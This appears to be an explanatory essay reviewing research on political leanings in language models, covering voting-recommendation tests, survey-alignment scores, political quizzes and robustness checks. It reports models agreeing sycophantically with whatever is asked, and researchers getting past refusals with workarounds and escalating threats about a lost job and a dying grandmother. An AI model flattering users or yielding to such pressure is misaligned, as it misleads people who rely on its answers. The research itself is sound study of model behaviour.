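# Biases in large language models: algorithmic limitations or psychological characteristics?

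## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Large language models are computer programs that generate text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT. Researchers who put political and moral questions to such models have often found that the answers lean toward the views of some groups or parties over those of others. One interpretation, the defect reading, is that this leaning is a technical limitation that comes from the text the model learned from, the objective it learned under, or its later training. The other, the trait reading, is that the leaning is a disposition of the model, something like a character trait, and that psychological tests can measure it in roughly the same way as they do in people.

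The 2026 midterm elections in the United States provided a stark example. On October 21 Convovo, a research and design studio under the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, whom to vote for in 479 races. It asked each model three times per race, with web search switched on. The prompt asked for one name and added, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding" (Bot Mutiny, *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds*, 2026). Researchers call a prompt a forced choice when it makes the model pick one of the listed answers and bars neutrality or refusal. Convovo's main prompt was close to this, but it listed no candidates.

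The journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, analyzed Convovo's published data. GPT named the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that gave a major-party candidate (97%), and Grok named the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%). These percentages exclude refusals, 313 from GPT and 375 from Grok. Over all 1,437 answers per model, the shares drop to about 75% and 66%. Local opinion doesn't explain the pattern, since GPT named the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok named the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

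The searches can support the defect reading. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. On this reading, the slanted pages led to a slanted recommendation. But the same searches can also support a view very close to the trait reading, because each model generates its own search terms. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Parikh took the searches as evidence that the model has an implicit set of values, which could also show up when users ask less direct questions.

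The leaning also depended on the set-up. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT in 43. Because both changes were made at once, the test can't show which mattered. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined the original question, and OpenAI objected that a test through its developer interface does not reflect what ChatGPT users see. Parikh replied that simple workarounds got the apps to give largely the same recommendations. Still, users rarely get such answers unprompted. Shortly before the election, a Princeton project had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 voting-advice answers.

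### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review, write this as

P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ)

where xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training has fixed.

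To turn the probabilities into an answer, the software has to pick a token. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to the Democrat and 0.4 to the Republican at the point where a name is due. If the software samples from those probabilities, it names the Democrat in about six runs in ten. If it always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), it names the Democrat every time. A setting called temperature (T) gives results between these two. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so at T = 0.5 the Democrat's 0.6 becomes about 0.69. A fairly small difference in probability can therefore produce a lopsided tally. Repeating the question at a low temperature mostly shows that the software is repeatable and reveals little about how large that difference is.

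Everything the model conditions on goes into x₍<ₜ₎, including the user's question, the search results, whatever the chatbot has stored from earlier conversations, and the system prompt, which consists of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's words. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, quote a system prompt that allows Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Because these inputs can differ, two people who type the same question can get different answers from identical parameters. Switching off search, as Convovo did, changed only the network's input.

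The parameters come from two phases of training. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of books, articles and web pages. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no training to be helpful or polite. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often by using people's ratings of its answers to make the kinds of answer they prefer more probable. Nearly every model the public uses has gone through both phases. A leaning could enter in either phase or come later from the prompt.

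### How psychologists measure a trait

In psychology, a trait is an enduring tendency, such as shyness or determination, while a state is temporary, such as being nervous this afternoon. Psychologists can't observe shyness directly, so they treat it as a construct, an attribute they infer from behaviour because it helps explain and predict that behaviour. Psychometrics is the study of how to make such inferences well.

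The usual tool is an inventory, a questionnaire of many items whose combined score is meant to measure the trait. The Big Five Inventory, for instance, measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism with 44 items, which people rate on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". This method assumes that the trait causes the answers, which Ye and colleagues identify as a main difference from ordinary AI testing. An AI benchmark averages results across many tasks and ranks the models, which doesn't require that assumption.

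Some questionnaire items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait being measured. On a scale for extraversion, agreeing with "I am an extrovert" raises the score and agreeing with "I am an introvert" lowers it. If a respondent gives both a 4 out of 5, the scorer flips the second answer to a 2, and the average is 3, the middle of the scale. Had both items been worded in the same direction, the same habit of agreeing would have given a 4, and the respondent would have looked like an extrovert. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes language models that endorse both statements. This is a case of response bias, a tendency to favour one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. The paper connects this bias to post-training, which can reward agreement for its own sake.

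Psychologists judge any such score by its reliability and its construct validity. Reliability is how consistent the results are when someone repeats the test or compares its items with one another. Construct validity is how well the test measures the characteristic it is said to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model that answers 4 to every item gets the same score each time, but the score measures its habit of answering 4. *From Prompts to Constructs* also raises a subtler problem. A model that reliably scores as agreeable may just be reproducing the most typical response in its training text.

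### Four questions in one

Whether a leaning is a technical limitation or a psychological characteristic is at least four questions in one: where the leaning comes from, whether it is stable, whether it is a fault, and what it belongs to. The answers depend on each other less than the wording suggests.

Biases in language models can have different origins. During Japan's general election in February 2026, researchers gave five AI models profiles of voters and asked which party to support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for left-leaning profiles, which Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) attributes to the sources the models could reach. In other cases, researchers suspect training. *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models* (2024) separates "training" bias, which comes from the text, from "algorithmic"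 bias, which comes from the developer's later filtering. It reports that GPT-4's answers about abortion were more liberal than GPT-3.5's in every language tested, by 30.4% in Polish and 25.5% in Swedish, and attributes the shift to OpenAI's filtering. That attribution is less certain than the shift itself, because the two versions differ in more than their filters. Even a complete causal history would not settle whether a bias is an algorithmic limitation or a psychological characteristic, because human traits also have causes, in genes and upbringing.

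Stability means that a leaning recurs, but a claim of stability must specify whether it recurs across repeated sampling, rewording, a different order of answers, or a different setting. The Princeton audit varied one part of the setting, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. This small shift ran in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, which we would not expect from a single fixed disposition. Even perfect stability would not by itself favour the trait reading, because defects can be stable too, as in a thermometer that always reads two degrees high.

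Whether a leaning is a fault depends on how the model should behave, which measurement can't determine. GPT's Democratic picks in Republican districts are errors if the model should mirror local voters, but if it shouldn't take sides, every pick is an error, even those local voters would agree with. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, point out that political scientists avoid the term "political bias" because bias means deviation from neutrality, which has no agreed definition. They instead measure ideology, as a pattern of expressed positions.

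What a leaning belongs to is probably the least familiar of the four. It might belong to the network, in which case it should turn up whatever role the model plays. It might belong to a persona, a character that a prompt or training has set up and in whose voice the model answers. Aldahoul and colleagues told 43 models to answer as a voter, a Supreme Court justice or a member of Congress, and they describe the results as "role-conditioned ideological patterns". On their account a model has no single ideology underneath, only a family of response distributions that shift with role and instructions. (They also found that their main conclusions largely survived when they dropped the role from the prompt, so the roles can't be doing all the work.)

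The test itself might also produce the apparent leaning. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues this about personality and value questionnaires, and the same concern applies to political ones. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado objects that a forced choice among preset answers does not resemble the way people normally use these systems. In Sweden, researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared the resulting texts, just over 148,000, with the positions of the parliamentary parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the texts favoured no single party and that GPT's were mostly neutral, while Grok's deviated on migration, crime and gender. This doesn't refute Convovo's 97%,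 because Swedish parties differ from American ones, but it makes it hard to treat that figure as a fact about GPT apart from the question that produced it.

### Two literatures

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) make the clearest early statement of the trait reading in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave personality and value inventories to openly available models, on the assumption that language models "inadvertently yet inevitably, acquire psychological traits (metaphorically speaking)" from their training text. They disclaim any wish to humanise the models and say that models exhibit, "or, more precisely, mimic", human characteristics. They left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, partly because those models' outputs vary from run to run and partly because undocumented filtering might alter them.

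On the technical side, Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful bias follows from the design of any current language model. Resnik writes that "there is no bug to be fixed here," but this is still a severe form of the defect reading, because the limitation lies in the objective of matching human text and no patch can remove it.

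The two positions are more similar than their labels suggest. Both trace a model's leanings to the people who wrote the training text, and both expect every model trained this way to have some. They differ on what to do next. Pellert and colleagues want to profile the leanings and find out how they affect a model's behaviour, while Resnik wants to reconsider the design.

No paper seems to test the two readings directly against each other. The opposition has to be constructed from two mostly separate bodies of work, bias research in language technology and AI psychometrics. A few papers come close to such a test. Khetan and Khetan distinguish the stage of training at which bias enters from the values that underlie it, study the values, and warn that calling a model left-leaning is already a "personification". *Large Language Models as Political Actors* objects to treating bias as a technical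 flaw, but its alternative is cultural and philosophical. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) detect bias using item response theory, a psychometric method that accounts for differences between items. The separation between the two fields is clear in Ye and colleagues' long review of the psychometric work, which refers readers interested in AI fairness to other surveys.

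Bias researchers write about harm, fairness and mitigation, and usually want a lower number. Psychometricians write about constructs, reliability and validity, and want a number that measures what it is supposed to measure, whether it is high or low. The word "bias" is misleading because the two fields use it differently. In bias research it is a property of the model, while in psychometrics "test bias" is a property of the questionnaire, whose items give some groups of respondents an unintended advantage or disadvantage.

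## Which demographic and political viewpoints the models reflect

Both readings are attempts to explain findings that come from comparing answers to the same questions. Researchers put the questions to a model and see which people's or political parties' answers are closest to its own. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this for nine models and 60 US demographic groups. The models, from OpenAI and the smaller developer AI21 Labs, all predate GPT-4, so the scores are out of date. The method still deserves a close look because some of the results depend on it.

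### Nine models and sixty groups

The questions came from the American Trends Panel, a series of polls in which the Pew Research Center asks thousands of Americans about guns, privacy, religion, family life and much else. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 of these polls, which Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. For each question they did the following:

1. They worked out how a group's answers divided among the options, using Pew's weights to correct for who happened to respond.
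2. They gave the model the same question, with the options lettered A, B, C and so on.
3. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each letter as the next token. They ignored all other tokens, set aside the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to one.
4. They measured the distance between the model's distribution and the group's.

Reading the probabilities directly avoids the lopsided tallies that come from always taking the likeliest token.

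They used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The answer options are numbered 1 to N in order, and the amount of movement is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps. If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" should count as closer to them than one that always answered "not at all". Many common measures ignore the order of the options and would rate the two models as equally wrong.

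The alignment score is one minus this distance divided by the largest distance possible, averaged over the set of questions Q:

A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − WD(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)]

Here D₁(q) and D₂(q) are the two distributions for question q, WD is the distance between them, and N is the number of options, so N − 1 is the distance from one end of the scale to the other. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical.

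Suppose a question has four ordered options, a model always picks the first, and a group's answers split 40/30/20/10 across the four. To turn the model's answers into the group's, 30% of them have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0. The largest possible distance is 3, so the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

The model in the example always gives the group's most popular answer. A model that put 25% on each option for every question would be at a distance of only 0.5 and would score 0.83. So a model that answers more or less at random can get a higher score for representativeness than one that always gives the majority answer.

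None of the nine models matched the views of the American public well. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models' views differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change differ from each other.

The best-known result is that the base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants or Roman Catholics, while the answers from OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. The table gives the scores for two pairs of models.

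| Group | davinci (OpenAI, base) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, post-trained) | j1-grande (AI21, base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, post-trained) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Republicans | 0.769 | 0.679 | 0.797 | 0.776 |
| Democrats | 0.781 | 0.718 | 0.792 | 0.795 |
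| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 | 0.815 | 0.808 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.791 | 0.779 |

The post-trained text-davinci-003 fits every group in the table worse than davinci does, including the very liberal. Its score drops less with them (0.057) than with the very conservative (0.111), so the change is not simply a move to the left. The two models also descend from different base models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. The AI21 pair allows a cleaner comparison because j1-grande-v2-beta is a tuned version of j1-grande. The original is closer to Republicans and the tuned version to Democrats, but the scores change so little that Santurkar and colleagues group the tuned model with the base ones.

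The fit got worse for everyone because text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no real group of Democrats would. As the worked example shows, this kind of certainty lowers the score even when the chosen answer is the popular one. The researchers then sharpened each group's distribution until nearly all the weight sat on its most common answer, and repeated the comparison on contentious topics. The model's answers resembled the sharpened views of liberals and moderates, so it gave the typical liberal answer but didn't reflect the disagreement among liberals.

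Santurkar and colleagues name people aged 65 or over, the widowed, Mormons and frequent churchgoers as groups that all nine models represented poorly. They note that almost nobody over 65 appears in OpenAI's account of the people who rated answers for an earlier model, but they do not call this the cause, because information about the raters for OpenAI's products is not public. The gaps are small, however. For text-davinci-003, there is almost no difference between the oldest and youngest groups, and the very conservative have the lowest score of any group.

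The researchers also tried to steer the models towards 22 of the groups, on 500 questions where the groups often disagree. They prompted each model to answer as a member of a group by giving it an earlier survey answer, a short self-description, or an instruction to pretend. For each question they counted whichever method worked best, which is a generous way to score. Most models improved, but by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. The smallest gap was in text-davinci-002, which scored 0.817 for Democrats and 0.812 for Republicans after steering.

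The leaning wasn't uniform across topics either. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion. When the researchers computed how often a model's closest group on a topic was also its closest group overall, text-davinci-003 scored 0.575, hardly more than davinci's 0.562. This makes it harder to read the leaning as one general disposition, although the researchers point out that people hold inconsistent views too. They argue that models have no opinions and only reflect those of the people who shaped them. The broad pattern held when they shuffled the answer options and changed the instructions.

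### Political tests

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) used political quizzes instead of polls, giving 11 tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. A quiz such as the Political Compass Test converts answers into a position on its own political scale, which does not directly measure how close a model is to any group of people.

The software sent each question to the model separately, between two neutral phrases requesting one of the listed answers. GPT-3.5 then matched each reply to a permitted answer, and its matches agreed with Rozado's own judgement on 93% of a sample. If a model declined or gave no usable answer, the software repeated the question up to ten times. A third of GPT-4's replies were unusable, mostly statements that it had no political preferences, so its scores reflect only the remaining replies.

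Nearly all the tests placed the models left of centre. On the Political Compass, whose two axes run from −10 to 10, the average was −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one. A quiz that matches people with American parties put the models closer to the Democrats and Greens than to the Republicans and Libertarians. Its British edition put them closer to Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than to the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of the same models as centrist. Rozado has no explanation for this and suggests that researchers examine the validity of the tests.

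Rozado also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and they scored close to the centre. Rozado rightly calls this inconclusive as evidence that the leaning comes from post-training. About 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, and GPT-3.5's interpretation of the rest agreed with Rozado's only 56% of the time. The scores were also mostly indistinguishable from those of a program that picked answers at random. The base-model results in the 2023 study are uncertain for a similar reason, since its alignment score can rate near-random answers favourably. Those models did resemble one another in which groups they matched, which Santurkar and colleagues tentatively attribute to similar training text. It seems safest to say that OpenAI's post-trained models of that period leaned left and that nobody had yet measured the leaning of base models well.

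In a last experiment, Rozado built three versions of GPT-3.5 with chosen ideologies. He trained LeftWingGPT on about 7.6 million additional tokens of text from magazines such as *The Atlantic*, left-leaning writers, and left-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had generated. RightWingGPT got 6.8 million tokens from equivalent conservative sources. DepolarizingGPT got 17.1 million tokens, largely from a think tank that tries to reconcile the two sides. On the tests, the left and right versions moved in the intended directions, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the centre.

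This shows that a developer can set a model's political leaning in post-training with modest resources. Rozado warns against concluding that any developer did so on purpose, and the result doesn't show that. The result also somewhat weakens the trait reading, because a political disposition that a few million tokens can reverse would be unusually easy to change for a person.

Rozado also points out that a score near the centre can mean either that a model's answers are moderate or that its strong answers on both sides cancel out. DepolarizingGPT gave moderate answers, while the base models gave strong answers that cancelled out.

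### From ticking boxes to writing texts

People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, and Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would carry over to ordinary use. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied a very common use, help with writing. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as a request to write a blog post about an issue, from real conversations with chatbots. They then combined the issues with 1,000 of the templates and gave the resulting prompts to eight models. Another model sorted the responses on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

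The models often took a side even when the request was neutral. GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of these issues that stance was for or against. Models of different sizes from the same family behaved almost identically. Families differed most clearly on China. Qwen, a Chinese model, often wrote favourably about the country's political system, and the others did not.

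Röttger and colleagues found 20 of their issues on iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions, and compared the models' texts with the votes of self-described Democrats and Republicans. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. On a scale from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favour), their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

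On half of the issues, however, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party, so "reflecting the views of Democrats" doesn't quite describe them. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models were clearly against it (about −0.5). Röttger and colleagues suggest that a model may support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to be fair and kind, not because Democrats support it, but their data can't show whether this is true.

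### Outside the United States

For other countries, researchers often use surveys that ask the same questions in many places. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares models' answers with responses to the World Values Survey, whose latest wave covers 66 countries and regions. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country in the prompt moves a model's answers closer to those of that country's people, using 101 questions from the same survey with GPT-5.4 and three other models in seven languages.

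Comparisons across countries involve choices that a study of one country can avoid, such as whether to weight countries by population. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which uses the European Social Survey, deliberately omits these weights so that populous countries don't dominate the result. Including them could make a model appear closer to "Europeans", or further from them, even if its answers stayed the same.

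*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a Chalmers study of the 2026 Swedish election, allows the most direct comparison with the American results because it adapted the IssueBench method. The researchers took 97 of their 107 issues from online guides that match Swedish voters with parties and record where each of the eight parliamentary parties stands. In July and August 2026, they sent each request once to each of six models, with the temperature at zero.

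Researchers scored each text +2 if it argued only for a proposal, −2 if it argued only against it, and 0 if it was balanced, then averaged the scores over the 77 writing tasks. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 25 balanced texts and 37 against, and refused 3 times. Its average score was −0.46, while the other five models averaged +0.83.

The Social Democrats, Sweden's main centre-left party, were the closest party to all six models, at average distances between 1.45 and 1.52. But other parties were nearly as close, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Grok was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. In Bruinsma's summary, reported by Chalmers University of Technology, the models often come out near the centre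 of Swedish politics.

Grok differed from the other models mainly on particular issues. It was more favourable to deporting people with dual citizenship, banning burqas in public and making health and school staff report undocumented migrants. Users could easily override the models' default positions. When asked to argue against a proposal, each model did so in 97% to 99% of its texts. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified all the texts, and the researchers hadn't finished the planned check by human coders when the paper appeared.

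In a Washington Post test of six chatbots, covered by Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* on June 24, 2026, most leaned left. The Post counted how often an answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The left-only share was 70% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving both sides in 93% of its answers.

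Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, and on trans rights it gave only right-leaning arguments. This fits the Swedish results on gender. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a report on political quizzes given to seven chatbots, also identifies Grok as the one that had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

### Why one study finds a left lean and another the centre

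Both the Post's test and the Swedish one included Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a change of model can't explain the different results for these two. In the Post's test, DeepSeek argued only from the left in 70% of its answers. In the Swedish test, it was closest to a centre-left party, by a margin that could be due to chance.

How left-wing a model appears depends partly on the country. GPT-5.5's answers to the Post favoured higher taxes on the rich and a single-payer health system, in which the state pays for everyone's care. These are left-wing positions in the United States, but Sweden already has tax-funded healthcare, so supporting it would hardly set a model apart there. Bruinsma and colleagues offer a similar explanation, noting that Sweden is generally to the left of the United States on taxes and welfare.

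The number of parties in a study also affects where a model appears to stand. If the study has only Democrats and Republicans, any model that isn't exactly halfway between them comes out closer to one side. With eight parties, there are several in the middle that a model could be close to. Some findings don't depend on any of this, though. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty in the Post's test, as older models had in IssueBench, and The Decoder notes that a majority of Americans have supported the death penalty for decades.

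The tasks also differed. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that the Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. The limit doesn't fully explain one-sided answers, because Gemini included both sides almost every time. The Swedish study asked for essays, speeches and letters of up to 1,024 tokens, but some of its supposedly neutral requests favoured one side. One example is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which a helpful assistant will answer with reasons in favour. This may be why, on neutral requests, every model argued against each of the 107 proposals in fewer than half of its texts.

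That tendency to agree has a large effect on the score. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on a progressive proposal, introducing a third legal gender, and +0.79 on a conservative one, repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. When a model writes in favour of both, the two texts score towards opposite ends of the party system, and the average falls in between. Rozado described this cancelling, which resembles response bias on a questionnaire. Grok opposed a third legal gender and strongly supported the repeal (+1.92), so it was the only model with a consistent position on this subject. Some of the difference between Grok and the "centrist" models may therefore be a difference in consistency.

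GPT came out in the middle for a different reason. At least half of its texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 issues, which is closer to what most people mean by moderate. But the voter guides give every party a position of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each issue, never 0, so a perfectly balanced text is at a distance of 1 from any party that mildly agrees or disagrees and 2 from any party that feels strongly either way. A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore come out closest to the party with the largest number of mild answers, whether it was on the left or the right. GPT's distances from the eight parties, all between 1.52 and 1.78, probably reflect how firmly the parties answered more than which of them GPT resembles.

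## What it takes for a leaning to count as stable

A leaning has to recur before it can be explained as either a defect or a trait. If a model sided with Democrats under one wording of a question and with Republicans under another, researchers would need to explain its inconsistency rather than a political leaning.

Researchers test whether a leaning is stable by changing something that should not affect it. They can resample the answer, reword or translate the question, reorder the answer options, or let the model write freely instead of picking an option. They can also negate a statement, in which case a stable view requires a different answer. For example, a model that agrees that a country should raise its minimum wage ought to disagree that the country should not. Passing one of these tests is only weak evidence that a model would pass the others.

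Anyone who claims that a leaning is stable also has to say what stays the same, whether that is the answer to each question, the total score, or only which side of the centre the score falls on. In the best-known experiment, a model contradicted itself on more than a third of the questions but still came out on the left every time.

### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test, one of the quizzes Rozado used, has 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of them forced the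 model to choose an option, and only three checked robustness in any way other than repeating the same prompt.

Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the propositions and the four options without instructing them to pick one. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth, a version of GPT-3.5, gave only one. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the propositions, and two versions of Mistral 7B did so for 75.8% and 71.0%. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95% and set out arguments for both sides in 63%.

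The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions. The harshest warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. GPT-3.5 now gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 still gave almost none. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped answering when the threats began.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes no side by default, the side it picks when forced to choose can't justify conclusions about the model. This seems slightly too strong. People who refuse to discuss politics at dinner still have political views, and a forced choice might bring out a preference that post-training normally suppresses. But such a preference should at least stay the same when the question changes slightly.

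To test this, the researchers wrote ten versions of the sentence that introduces each proposition and ran them at a temperature of zero on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that had given the most valid answers. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. The gaps between wordings were larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart.

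GPT-3.5 also gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral to 14. GPT-3.5, for example, agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. A model's position can therefore shift while the direction of its leaning stays the same, because the contradictions affect only some of the propositions and the rest keep the total on the same side. A score of −3.2 for GPT-3.5 is meaningless without the prompt, but the finding that it comes out left of centre on this test when forced to choose held up.

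In a last experiment, the models had to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any. This one-way movement looks more like response bias than the shift towards right-leaning and libertarian answers that Röttger and colleagues describe. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, later coded the test's propositions and found that on the social axis, agreement counts as right-wing on 25 and as left-wing on only 10. A model that agrees less often with the propositions, regardless of their content, will therefore look more libertarian.

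### One policy or a whole worldview

A model could also answer every question reliably but have no politics in the usual sense, if its stances on different policies were inconsistent with each other. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes political bias from political worldview. A model shows political bias if it reliably takes a side on a single policy, and has a worldview if its stances are also consistent across policies.

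They collected 239 statements from online voter guides in seven European countries and gave them to six models, including GPT-3.5. Each statement had to pass these tests:

1. Out of 30 answers to the same prompt, the share in favour had to be clearly different from half. The researchers required the 95% confidence interval to exclude both 45% and 55%.
2. The model had to take the same side on three paraphrases of the statement.
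3. It had to take the opposite side when the statement contained a "not", and again when a word of opposite meaning reversed it.
4. Swapping the answer labels, such as "favorable or detrimental", had to leave the answer unchanged.

Six students also answered 50 of the statements and their variants. The table compares their consistency with that of the models, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 when two sets of answers agree completely, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. It should be close to 1 for paraphrases and strongly negative for reversed statements.

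| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students on paraphrases, but no model came near them on negation. This is worse news for the idea that a model holds a view than a drifting score is. Somebody who supports a policy has to recognize a statement that rejects it, and these models often agreed with both. (The students weren't perfect either, so some of the difficulty lies in the sentences.)

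Ceron and colleagues then looked only at statements that had passed every test. All the models matched left-leaning parties best on these statements, but the researchers think a left lean can be reliably claimed only for the two largest, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. The medium and large models supported environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society. Llama 2 13B and the two largest also supported law and order, which right-leaning parties usually champion. The models generally took no clear side on migration. The researchers concluded that the models had political biases but not a consistent worldview.

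The support for law and order is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Many voters want both a generous welfare state and tough policing, and they aren't incoherent just because parties bundle policies into left and right. The missing stance on migration matters more. Few issues divide left and right as sharply, so a general left-wing disposition ought to show up there.

### Newer models and harder tests

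These two studies describe models that are long out of date. More recent work confirms the main pattern and shows how much each kind of change matters.

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, extended the European dataset with grammatical rewrites that keep the meaning. "Organizers should be able to request a certificate", for example, becomes "What the organizers should be able to request is a certificate". They tested four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on a seven-point scale of agreement. For Gemma 3 4B, the smaller of two Google models, the typical differences between two answers were:

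- 0.24 to 0.42 points when only the random sampling differed;
- 0.63 to 1.23 points when the grammar differed;
- 2.10 to 2.31 points when the policy differed.

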